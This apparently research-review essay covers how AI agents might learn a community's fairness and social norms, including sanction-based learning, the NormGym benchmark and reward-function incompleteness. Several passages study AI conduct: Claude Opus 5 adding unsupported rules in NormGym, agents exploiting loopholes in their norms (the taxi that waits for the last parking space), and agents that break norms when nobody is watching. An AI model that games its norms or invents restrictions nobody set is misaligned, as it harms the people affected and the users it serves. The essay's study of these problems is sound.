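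A more serious objection is that an agent pursuing a goal within limits will look for the best action they still allow, and a very capable agent may find a harmful one that no rule covers. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. For example, people may freely say things that others find interesting, and this norm works because nobody is very good at being interesting. A system that could make its words almost impossible to ignore would follow the same norm with very different results.

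Fairness rules have such gaps too. In Kagel and colleagues' experiment, proposers who alone knew that the chips were worth more to them offered a nearly equal division of chips and kept most of the money. An agent with a strict rule to divide chips equally could do the same in every negotiation, and it would have a reason to seek out goods whose value the other side could not see.

Shah replies that an agent will very likely find a way around its norms if they never update. If the norms keep evolving, the approach may work, but they would have to change as fast as the world does. Shah thinks it is too early to say whether they can.

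That condition is hard to meet because a community usually has to notice a harm before it can agree on a rule against it. If an agent closes thousands of unequal deals in an afternoon, people may not notice the pattern until long after the other parties have lost their money. When a gap in the rules is unusually profitable, the agent would do better to ask before exploiting it.

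## Learning a community's rules from its sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents used Bayesian rule induction to learn rules from what others did, and no agent punished another. In real communities, people respond to violations by frowning, complaining, gossiping or no longer inviting the offender. These sanctions can settle questions that ordinary behaviour leaves open. Walkers who keep to the path may just dislike wet grass, but if a passer-by shouts at someone for crossing the lawn, there is probably a rule against it.

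### A classification that the group enforces

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast call such a system a normative order. The community publicly classifies actions as acceptable or unacceptable, and its members punish the unacceptable ones. The order lasts as long as enough members find it worthwhile to comply and to punish, given that the others do.

The people who classify actions need not be the ones who punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful and citizen juries could declare someone an outlaw. Iceland had no public enforcers. Citizens had a duty to shun outlaws and could take their property or even kill them without repercussions.

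Almost any rule can become a social norm. One group might punish people who keep more than half of a windfall, while another punishes people who haggle with a seller. A newcomer cannot deduce such rules from general principles and has to find out which acts the group punishes.

Normative competence is the ability to learn a community's rules from its sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows Hadfield and co-authors in describing it as detecting sanctions, working out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusting both what one does and what one punishes.

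An agent can have good values and still lack normative competence, the ability to learn and follow a group's rules. A generous visitor to Papua New Guinea might offer 70 per cent of the money in an ultimatum game and not understand why the responder refuses. A competent agent can follow the rules of a group even if it does not share the group's values. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue that existing alignment methods cannot produce normative competence because they fit AI systems to individuals, or to an aggregate of individuals, rather than to what a group enforces. The distinction between individuals and the group is less sharp when researchers ask individuals what their group considers appropriate, as Krupka and Weber did, but somebody has to collect those answers for every group, and again whenever the norm changes.

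### Rules with no direct purpose

Many rules that groups enforce seem arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask what an AI system would learn about making arrows from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

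A system that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to work out what makes an arrow fly well might leave the feathers unsmoked. But the village treats such arrow-making practices as rules. The other villagers mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. People may still care deeply about the silly rules they follow. A rule for sharing money is important because the recipient gains, while a rule about which of two identical slices of cake a guest should take would be silly.

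Their model gives one reason why silly rules might be useful. Members of a group meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of a violation and the other as a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and others never do. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff to signal that they will punish, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff.

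Members know all the rules, but not how many of the others are punishers. Each member estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as

p = (a + punishers seen) / (a + b + all partners seen)

where a and b represent the member's initial belief. If signalling costs nothing, an important meeting is worth 2p − 1 to the victim on average, so staying in the group pays when p is above one half. Members who leave get zero from then on.

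Suppose 60 per cent of the group are punishers and a member with little experience starts with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, which also gives p = 0.6. If the first partner is not a punisher, p falls to 1.2/3 = 0.4. Without silly rules, four in ten such members will be misled in this way by their first meeting. If nine meetings in ten involve silly rules, a member sees about ten partners for each important meeting. After ten partners, p is below one half only if four or fewer were punishers, and the chance of that is 17 per cent.

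The simulations match this calculation when signalling is only a small burden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. When 60 per cent of members were punishers but members were unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of meetings involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent were punishers, and leaving was therefore the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When members already had a reliable idea of how many others would punish, silly rules only made membership more burdensome.

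The model therefore explains how people can use silly rules to tell whether a group enforces its rules, but not how a newcomer learns what the rules are. For an AI system that has learned them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. If the system cannot follow them all, it should compromise on the dress code before the speed limit. They also ask what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, since people would then have less evidence of whether others still enforced the important ones.

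### Practice at punishing

Silly rules may also help a group learn to enforce its norms. Köster and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning agents that foraged for berries in a simulated world. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which took part in each 1,000-step episode. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to earn only 1 point for each berry it ate. The delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the harm.

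Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating a poisonous berry marked the agent in a way that only others could see, and anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well. An agent that ate the harmless taboo berry gained 4 points but lost 35 if another agent punished it, so eating it was worthwhile only if the chance of punishment was below about 11 per cent.

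The agents learned to avoid the poison when there was one taboo, but never when there were none. Groups with one taboo also earned more than groups without any, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Groups with the extra, silly taboo did better still in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found clear advantages in the fourth and fifth, and weaker evidence of one in the sixth.

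The agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at punishing marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Adding a second taboo led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Recognising a marked agent and aiming the beam take the same skills whichever berry the offender ate, but agents have to learn each taboo berry separately.

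Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more at first spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among populations with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. Because everything the agents did affected the others, the researchers also tested each agent alone in a room with a single object. Agents from the two-taboo populations were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

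The researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded the agents for punishing offenders. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn to enforce a given classification, but not where the classification comes from or why anyone would enforce it if doing so left them worse off.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the classification emerges from the agents' own behaviour. Whenever one agent was close enough to zap another, every agent learned what the first had seen and whether it had fired. Firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Each agent used these records to train a neural network classifier that predicted whether the group would disapprove of what the agent was looking at.

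An agent earned a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval, and lost twice as much for zapping when the classifier did not. It earned no bonus for complying, but complying helped it avoid being zapped. One zap froze it for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards took away 10 points and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

In one of the two games, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster as its share of the field increased. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half preferred green. All the agents could gain by settling on one colour, but they disagreed about which one, and each would rather eat than plant. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so others could see what it had been doing.

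In 20 runs, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than similar agents without the classifier. They did not zap less, so they benefited from using zapping differently. But some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who did not plant, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonuses reinforced it. A newcomer to such a group could show perfect normative competence by helping maintain a norm that left everyone worse off.

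In the second game, which was about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with access to every sanction.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let the learning continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They were not sure why, but the classifiers may have lost the ability to judge a violation once it became rare, which allowed it to return. If so, an agent that keeps learning a norm also needs a way to retain the parts that people no longer break.

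### A test with fifty unfamiliar norms

These simulated agents needed millions of steps of experience, but a care robot on its first day would have to learn much faster. NormGym tests whether language models can. Li and colleagues placed a newcomer in a simulated café with other agents, all subject to a hidden norm. They invented 50 norms, so that a model could not succeed by recalling familiar etiquette:

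| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue takes one step left, then runs straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents may occupy a marked zone |

The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm, but a red X then appears on it for one step, visible to everyone. Its total reward is

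10 × goals completed − 0.1 × steps − 5 × collisions − 20 × sanctions

A single sanction therefore cancels the reward for both goals.

The model first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its current guess about the norm. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the model can see another agent being sanctioned. The researchers then hold the model's last guess fixed and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in a different layout, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

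The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the newcomer completed both goals without a violation:

| Newcomer | Café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Best reinforcement learning agent, trained separately on each norm | 12.7 | 2.0 |
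| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People, best result for each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The main difficulty was finding the norm. Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule. Most of what the leading models learned carried over to new layouts. The reinforcement learning agents trained for a million steps on each norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models, but this training helped them little outside the café.

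The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues counted only the best human result for each norm, but did not give the models the same advantage.

### Whose sanctions the models learned from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this guess for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being sanctioned, and revised it only after being sanctioned itself. By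 contrast, most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own experience.

An agent that learns rules mainly from its own violations harms other people as it learns. For example, a care robot that learns each rule only after upsetting a resident will upset many of them.

The models also added rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent were unsupported additions and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. For one queueing norm, it correctly described where to stand but added restrictions on the exit route and on areas around the queue. Extra rules like these may do little harm in a café, but they could lead an agent that divides money to refuse acceptable offers.

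Wynn and colleagues found a similar problem when the sanction was silence. A small language model joined two others discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." A memory of the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms. It did better with a separate component for working out the norm. But when the others also had habits that they did not enforce, the newcomer copied those too, even when the researchers penalised unnecessary imitation.

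In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol was less easily misled. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six. However, the test covered only norms it had already mastered, and a red X showed it which move was wrong, whereas a newcomer met with silence has to guess.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate in the café rose from zero to 13.7 per cent when they trained it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. It still learned almost nothing from what other agents did.

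NormGym also leaves out part of normative competence. Its newcomer can only move or wait, so it never has to decide whom to sanction. People can learn this by watching others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* is about metanorms, the informal rules about how to punish, which vary substantially between societies.

### A fixed weight on sanctions

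NormGym's formula gives a sanction a weight of 20 whatever the norm is, and the newcomer has to discover the norm. Similarly, in Krupka and Weber's formula, γ stays fixed while the ratings N(a) change with the situation. A designer can therefore build the weight into an agent as a fixed parameter and let the agent learn the content of the norm.

But the norm does not change during the 200 steps or between learning and testing, so NormGym measures how well an agent learns a norm, not whether it notices a change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that cannot quickly discard outdated norms may perpetuate them. The risk is greater if the robots also punish. If a community stops caring about a rule but its robots' classifiers no longer learn, the robots will go on sanctioning people who break it, and a newcomer would reasonably conclude that the rule is still in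 force.

### Violations that nobody sees

Like the shoplifter in Arnold and colleagues' simulated shop, an agent that puts weight on sanctions has a reason to avoid them but no reason to respect the norm when it is unlikely to be caught. If others in NormGym noticed fewer than one violation in twenty, the agent should take any forbidden shortcut that saves ten steps, which is worth 1 point. But NormGym penalizes every violation, so a high score there cannot show whether an agent would behave this way.

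People also comply for mixed reasons. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm out of fear from sincerely endorsing it, which requires finding compliance rewarding in itself. One way to tell the two motives apart is to measure how much compliance depends on external rewards. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, most people waited at a traffic light even when alone and anonymous, so fear of sanctions cannot be their only motive.

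A designer could instead treat sanctions as evidence of the norm and put the fixed weight on the norm itself:

U = task reward − γ × P(the group would disapprove of the action)

This penalty applies whether or not anyone is watching. With γ = 20 and a 90 per cent chance that the group would disapprove, the forbidden shortcut saves the agent 1 point but incurs a penalty of 18. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier already makes this kind of prediction, but their agents earned a bonus only for punishing in line with those predictions.

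This removes the incentive to hide violations, but the agent still has to estimate disapproval correctly, and its data may be misleading because some violations are hard to detect. For example, responders in Kagel and colleagues' experiment seldom refused an offer when they did not know that the chips were worth more to the proposer. An agent trained on those replies would wrongly infer that the group approves of proposers keeping most of the money. To correct this, it would need to know how the responders would have reacted if they had known what the chips were worth to the proposer.

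### Rare, mistaken and unjust sanctions

People often let violations pass, so the absence of a sanction may be only weak evidence that an action is permitted. Suppose an agent assigns a 50 per cent chance to an action being forbidden, and assumes that people sanction one violation in ten and never sanction permitted actions. After seeing the action go unpunished once, the agent should lower its estimate only to 47 per cent. After ten unpunished cases, the estimate should still be 26 per cent. A learner that counts every unpunished act as approval, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do, could easily learn that a rarely enforced norm does not exist.

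When people follow a norm almost perfectly, there may be no violations to punish, and so no sanctions to learn from. NormGym avoids this problem by including an agent that breaks the norm. Without such an agent, a newcomer would have to learn from seeing others comply, which is the evidence the language models used least.

Agents may also sanction others for reasons besides disapproval. A driver may honk to criticise someone or to warn them of danger. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents could zap one another to get to a berry first, and the classifiers learned from those zaps too. The researchers suggest that an early norm may have been simply to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. A learner that mistakes such attacks for disapproval will treat the self-interest of whoever punishes most as a rule for everyone.

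Pairing a punishment with a stated reason could tell an artificial newcomer which of its actions caused offence. *Punish and Voice* studies punishment and messages, separately and together, in a public-good game. In its simulation, an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on both self-interest and how salient the norm is.

Even a learner that interprets every sanction correctly may learn an unjust norm. One of NormGym's allocation norms allows agents to share a marked zone only with members of their own social group. The groups are defined by shirt colour, and Li and colleagues chose the rule because it was arbitrary. But an agent that can learn this rule could learn racial segregation in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method might select deeply unfair norms in some games.

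The harm would be greater if the agent were also rewarded for punishing whatever the group punishes, because it would then help keep the unjust norm in place. A designer could leave out that reward and let the agent learn a community's norms without enforcing them. But the agent would still follow the segregation rule unless it had some other reason to refuse.

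## Knowledge of norms that behaviour does not supply

People who judge a division rely on facts that may appear neither in the division nor in anyone's reaction to it. Suppose a mother leaves $300,000, of which her daughter Rosa receives $200,000 and her son Tom $100,000. Whether this is fair depends on the background:

| Background fact | Effect on the judgement |
|---|---|
| Rosa had lent her mother $100,000 | The estate repays the loan, and each child inherits $100,000 |
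| Tom had already received $100,000 to buy a flat | Each child has had $200,000 in total |
| Rosa gave up her job to care for her mother | Many people would accept this as a reason for a larger share |
| Rosa was the executor and simply paid herself more | She has abused her role |
| The law reserves 40 per cent of the estate for each child | Tom can claim another $20,000 |

A utility function that depends only on payments must assign the same value to all five cases, and records of more estates would not help if they listed only the payments.

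Roles can also change what kind of act someone has performed, even when the movements are the same. A person who takes an item from a shop without paying has stolen it, unless they manage the shop. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses this example to explain rules that make one fact count as another.

### Why no reward function covers every case

A designer could try to write the missing facts into the reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that nobody can finish this task, which it compares to writing a contract.

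A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because the parties fail to imagine some situations, find others too expensive to negotiate, and leave out anything a court could not verify. They may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 does not settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

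Designers of reward functions face similar limits. A robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A person paid by the box will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because they expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if they break it. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Courts and customs supply them, so people can sign incomplete contracts without foreseeing everything.

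Adding a penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps nobody will care about the vase. But the patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

Increasing the weight on something measurable can even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a program rewarded for dividing estates equally might neglect old loans and years of care, which are harder to measure.

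This is a strong argument against a fixed list of outcomes with fixed weights, but it does not rule out every fixed parameter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves propose that an agent should incur a loss when it predicts that the community would judge its action wrongful, and that loss could have a fixed size.

They also suggest that when a group cares about an action, people form their preferences by anticipating how others will respond. If so, there may be no fixed individual weight to find. The comparison with contracts does not show this, because contracts have gaps even when the people who sign them have stable preferences.

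People learn the implied terms in childhood and can ask a lawyer when they are unsure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for tools that would let machines learn a community's norms in a similar way, but they offer no algorithm for doing so. They also leave open whether robots will need special legal institutions to resolve ambiguous cases.

### Laws, collections of rules and language models

Written law is the easiest source to inspect. Anyone can look up what share of an estate a child can claim, and a court can settle disputes about it. But laws leave out most everyday questions of fairness, such as how friends should split a restaurant bill when one of them ate only soup.

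Researchers have built collections of everyday rules that cover some of these questions. Social Chemistry (Forbes and colleagues) contains rules of thumb about ordinary situations, and NormBank (Ziems and colleagues) links norms to settings and roles. People can read and correct the entries. However, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) criticises work that sorts behaviour into two classes, because appropriateness is a matter of degree.

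Language models learn norms from far more text than any such collection contains, so they can respond to situations that nobody has listed. But a designer cannot easily find out which norms a model has learned or whether those norms are out of date. As Scheutz and Little point out, an agent that has learned only which actions to choose cannot represent a conflict between two norms.

### How well models predict familiar norms

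Strimling and colleagues tested models on 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans had rated the scenarios for appropriateness from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

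The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the participants gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates an action 2 and the other half rates it 8, a model that answers 5 makes no error, but every person is off by 3. None of the 37 behaviours involved dividing anything, so the results provide little evidence about fairness.

The models also made some odd mistakes. People rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.72 and reading in church 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 and 2.73. The models' errors were correlated, so a designer cannot rely on a second model to correct the first.

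Predicting how norms differ between societies is harder. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, rated from −2.5 to 2.5. In the table, the first column of figures shows the spread of each model's estimates across societies as a percentage of the spread in the survey. The second shows the average correlation between the model's estimates and the survey results, where 1 would mean that the model reproduced the pattern of differences perfectly.

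| Model | Size of differences, per cent of survey | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 0.33 |

Underestimating these differences between societies could change what an agent does, even if it gives norms the right weight. Suppose an action earns the agent 2.8 units, the agent puts a weight of 2 on norm ratings, and doing nothing has a rating of zero. If the action's true rating is −0.5 in one society and −1.5 in another, the penalties are 1 and 3, so the agent should act only in the first. If the agent's estimates halve the difference, to −0.75 and −1.25, the penalties are 1.5 and 2.5, and it acts in both.

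The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting in local languages instead of English helped modestly. But Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

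When the researchers did not name a society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Those ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so an agent that relied on such defaults could misjudge people even in the United States.

The survey was not nationally representative, and on average 70 per cent of each society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its results. The four models ran without extended reasoning, and newer models exist, so the figures may understate what the best current systems can do.

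A model that recognises a violation may still misjudge how people will respond to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that most of the closed models it tested rated the appropriateness of situations much as people did, but that models expected observers to intervene more than people expected. Open models overpredicted observers' anger by up to 27 per cent. An assistant with this bias might advise Tom to confront his sister when most people would let the matter rest.

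### Legal rules and learned customs in one agent

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with norms learned from data in a reinforcement learning agent. The written rules determine which actions are legal and safe, and the system replaces any other action with the closest permitted one. A second component learns from data which actions are socially acceptable. The agent can break these social norms, but doing so lowers its reputation, *w*, a number between 0 and 1.

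After each action, the new reputation is

min(*w* + α(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001, δ)

where δ measures how well the action complied and equals 1 for full compliance. Reputation therefore drops immediately after a violation but recovers gradually, and α (unrelated to the weight in Fehr and Schmidt's formula) controls how fast. The system multiplies positive rewards by the new reputation and negative rewards by 2 minus it. An agent with no reputation earns nothing for success and pays double for each cost.

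The researchers first tested this in a small grid where the goal was worth 100, each step cost 1 and a social norm forbade crossing the lawn. They calculated the total value of three routes, with later rewards counting slightly less:

| α | Worst trespass | Lesser trespass | No trespass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With α = 10, four compliant steps restore a lost reputation, so the agent can cross the lawn and recover before it reaches the goal. With α = 1.2, it cannot recover in time, so going around the lawn is best. But an agent that has just lost its whole reputation has little reason to avoid a second violation, because that would only delay its recovery.

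In the second experiment, the agent drove across a busy junction. The written rules covered the speed limit and who had priority, while the learned norms covered how sharply drivers accelerate and brake. The simulated drivers who supplied the data took between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. With α = 0.1, the agent that combined the rules and norms took about 225 on average, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from theirs in a statistical test. An agent with only the written rules crossed in about 150 steps by accelerating abruptly. An agent with only the learned norms took about 160 and drove through without giving way.

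The last comparison does not show that the combined agent had learned to value safety, because the simulator corrected its unsafe actions but not those of the agent with only learned norms. Varys and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot recognise behaviour as antisocial if it is legal and appears in the data. If many executors legally favoured themselves, an agent that learned from them would treat this as acceptable.

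### An agent that considers exceptions

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, also combines explicit norms with reinforcement learning, but it lets different parties argue about when a norm applies. Each party has an "avatar", a program that contains its arguments. In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi is about to pick up a customer on a city street, where a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar contains the argument that the vehicle should be an exception because it is a taxi. The police avatar contains the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby.

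A judge component accepts an argument if no other argument attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat every argument that does. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so it defeats the taxi exception, and the ban on stopping still applies. If two arguments attack each other, the judge can use a ranking of the parties to choose between them.

During training, the judge gives the agent a score of −1 for each violation. The agent learns to predict this score separately from its ordinary reward. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward:

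| Action | Expected reward | Expected violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. If there were no space nearby, the exception would apply and the taxi would stop on the road. The same structure could represent Rosa's inheritance. Her loan to her mother would be an exception to equal shares, and a receipt showing that her mother had repaid it would defeat the exception.

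Somebody has to supply these arguments, so Alcaraz developed a second program that extracts exceptions from data about behaviour, though it must be given the norms in advance. A third part of the thesis deals with norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its norms, for example by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. A taxi might learn to wait until the last parking space is taken, so that it is allowed to stop on the road.

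Alcaraz tested the taxi in a simulated environment, the extraction program on standard datasets, and the remedies for norm avoidance in small artificial worlds. These separate tests cannot show how a wrongly extracted exception would affect the taxi's driving.

The basic version also counts all violations equally, so it would choose one serious violation over two trivial ones, although Alcaraz describes how to add weights or rank the norms. After training, a designer can remove the avatars to protect the parties' private information. An operator can still switch some norms on or off, but adding a new one requires retraining, so a deployed taxi would not keep up with a changing community by itself.

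### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Even an agent with the right norm and a list of exceptions can apply the norm in a way that defeats its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), describe a shopper who brings twelve giant cases of bottles to a checkout for "12 items or less". The shopper has obeyed the sign but annoyed everyone waiting behind. In a real case in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting at a crosswalk blocked the path of a person in a wheelchair.

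Arnold and Scheutz take the spirit of a norm to be what people most want to preserve about it when circumstances change. For example, a driver at a red light should move if another car is about to crash into theirs. An agent like that of Varys and colleagues, which always puts legal rules above social norms, would not move unless somebody had written in this exception.

Sanctions are a poor guide to how literally a norm should be read, because people often respond to an overly literal reading by rolling their eyes or losing trust. Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that training on human comparisons of actions would be enough. They ask how many comparisons a system would need to learn what "wait for your turn" requires, and whether people would agree on the answers. The later tests of language models do not resolve these doubts, because a model can predict the average rating people give to reading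 in church without being able to identify when a reason for the norm no longer applies.

They propose that an agent learn four things:

- how to recognise the social context, such as someone asking for directions
- which explicit norms apply in it
- which of those norms to follow when they conflict
- which permitted action best achieves its goal

They consider only the last of these solved. Requests for directions are hard to recognise because they can happen in a hotel lobby, at a subway station or by text message, and these situations have few physical features in common. The norm of answering truthfully also has exceptions, such as when a stranger wants directions to someone's home or a robber wants to find the exit.

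An agent that accepts new exceptions is also easier to manipulate. People who break norms often claim that nobody will suffer or that they serve a higher purpose. If Rosa asked an assistant to pay her more because her brother "would have wanted it", the assistant would need to judge whether this was a good reason or an excuse. Arnold and Scheutz therefore want agents to state their reasons and to limit which norms they reason about. For instance, a robot in a grocery shop should not make judgements about medical protocols.

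### When any source may be wrong

In *Learning Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski proposes that a learner should treat no source of feedback as certain. Teachers make mistakes, people approve of the wrong things, and explicit rules hold only in typical cases. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make errors, and native speakers can usually recognise a mistake even though they cannot state all the rules of grammar.

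Suppose an assistant starts with even odds that Rosa and Tom's division is unfair. If a collection of rules that the assistant considers right 80 per cent of the time classifies the division as unfair, the odds rise to 4 to 1. If a language model that is right 70 per cent of the time independently agrees, its agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3 and raises the probability to about 90 per cent. But if the model learned its answer from the same collection, its agreement adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

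The assistant also needs to know where the figures of 80 and 70 per cent came from. If people supplied them, the figures may be wrong too, and so may any feedback on those figures. Demski wants a system that learns at all these levels together, so that evidence about one level can improve what it learns at the others.

Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, finds none of the suggested ways of doing this satisfactory. A learner that revises its own methods still depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners might reach different conclusions. He also objects that language has no single standard of correct use, since journalism and fiction follow different norms. This objection matters less for Rosa's assistant, which could learn a separate standard for each community, but the assistant would still need starting assumptions about whom to believe.

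Taylor Olson of Northwestern University argues that some of these assumptions should be basic moral norms that do not depend on social feedback. Without such "guard rails", a system that learns norms from others will be ethical only if they happen to teach it good ones. If everyone around the assistant believed that daughters deserve half as much as sons, more feedback from them would make it more confident that Rosa should get less.

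## Whether social agreement settles what is fair

If everyone around an assistant believes that daughters deserve half as much as sons, the assistant has good evidence of what its community considers fair, but that belief alone does not show that the division is fair.

People who appeal to social agreement may mean that it is evidence of which standard a group uses, or that it makes a division fair, so that a group with a settled standard cannot be mistaken about what is fair. Krupka and Weber's ratings measure agreement in the first sense. Experiments can test whether agreement is good evidence of a group's standard, but not whether it makes a division fair, because another survey would only collect more opinions, and the dispute is about what those opinions can establish.

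A designer can set this dispute aside if the machine only has to predict complaints, but if the machine divides an estate, the designer has to decide whether it should ever depart from the local standard.

### Three travellers and a pie

In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines three strangers, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who find a blueberry pie in a forest. All three want to divide it fairly. Yancy thinks that means a third each, but Zaire, who is hungry, thinks it means half for Zaire and a quarter for each of the others.

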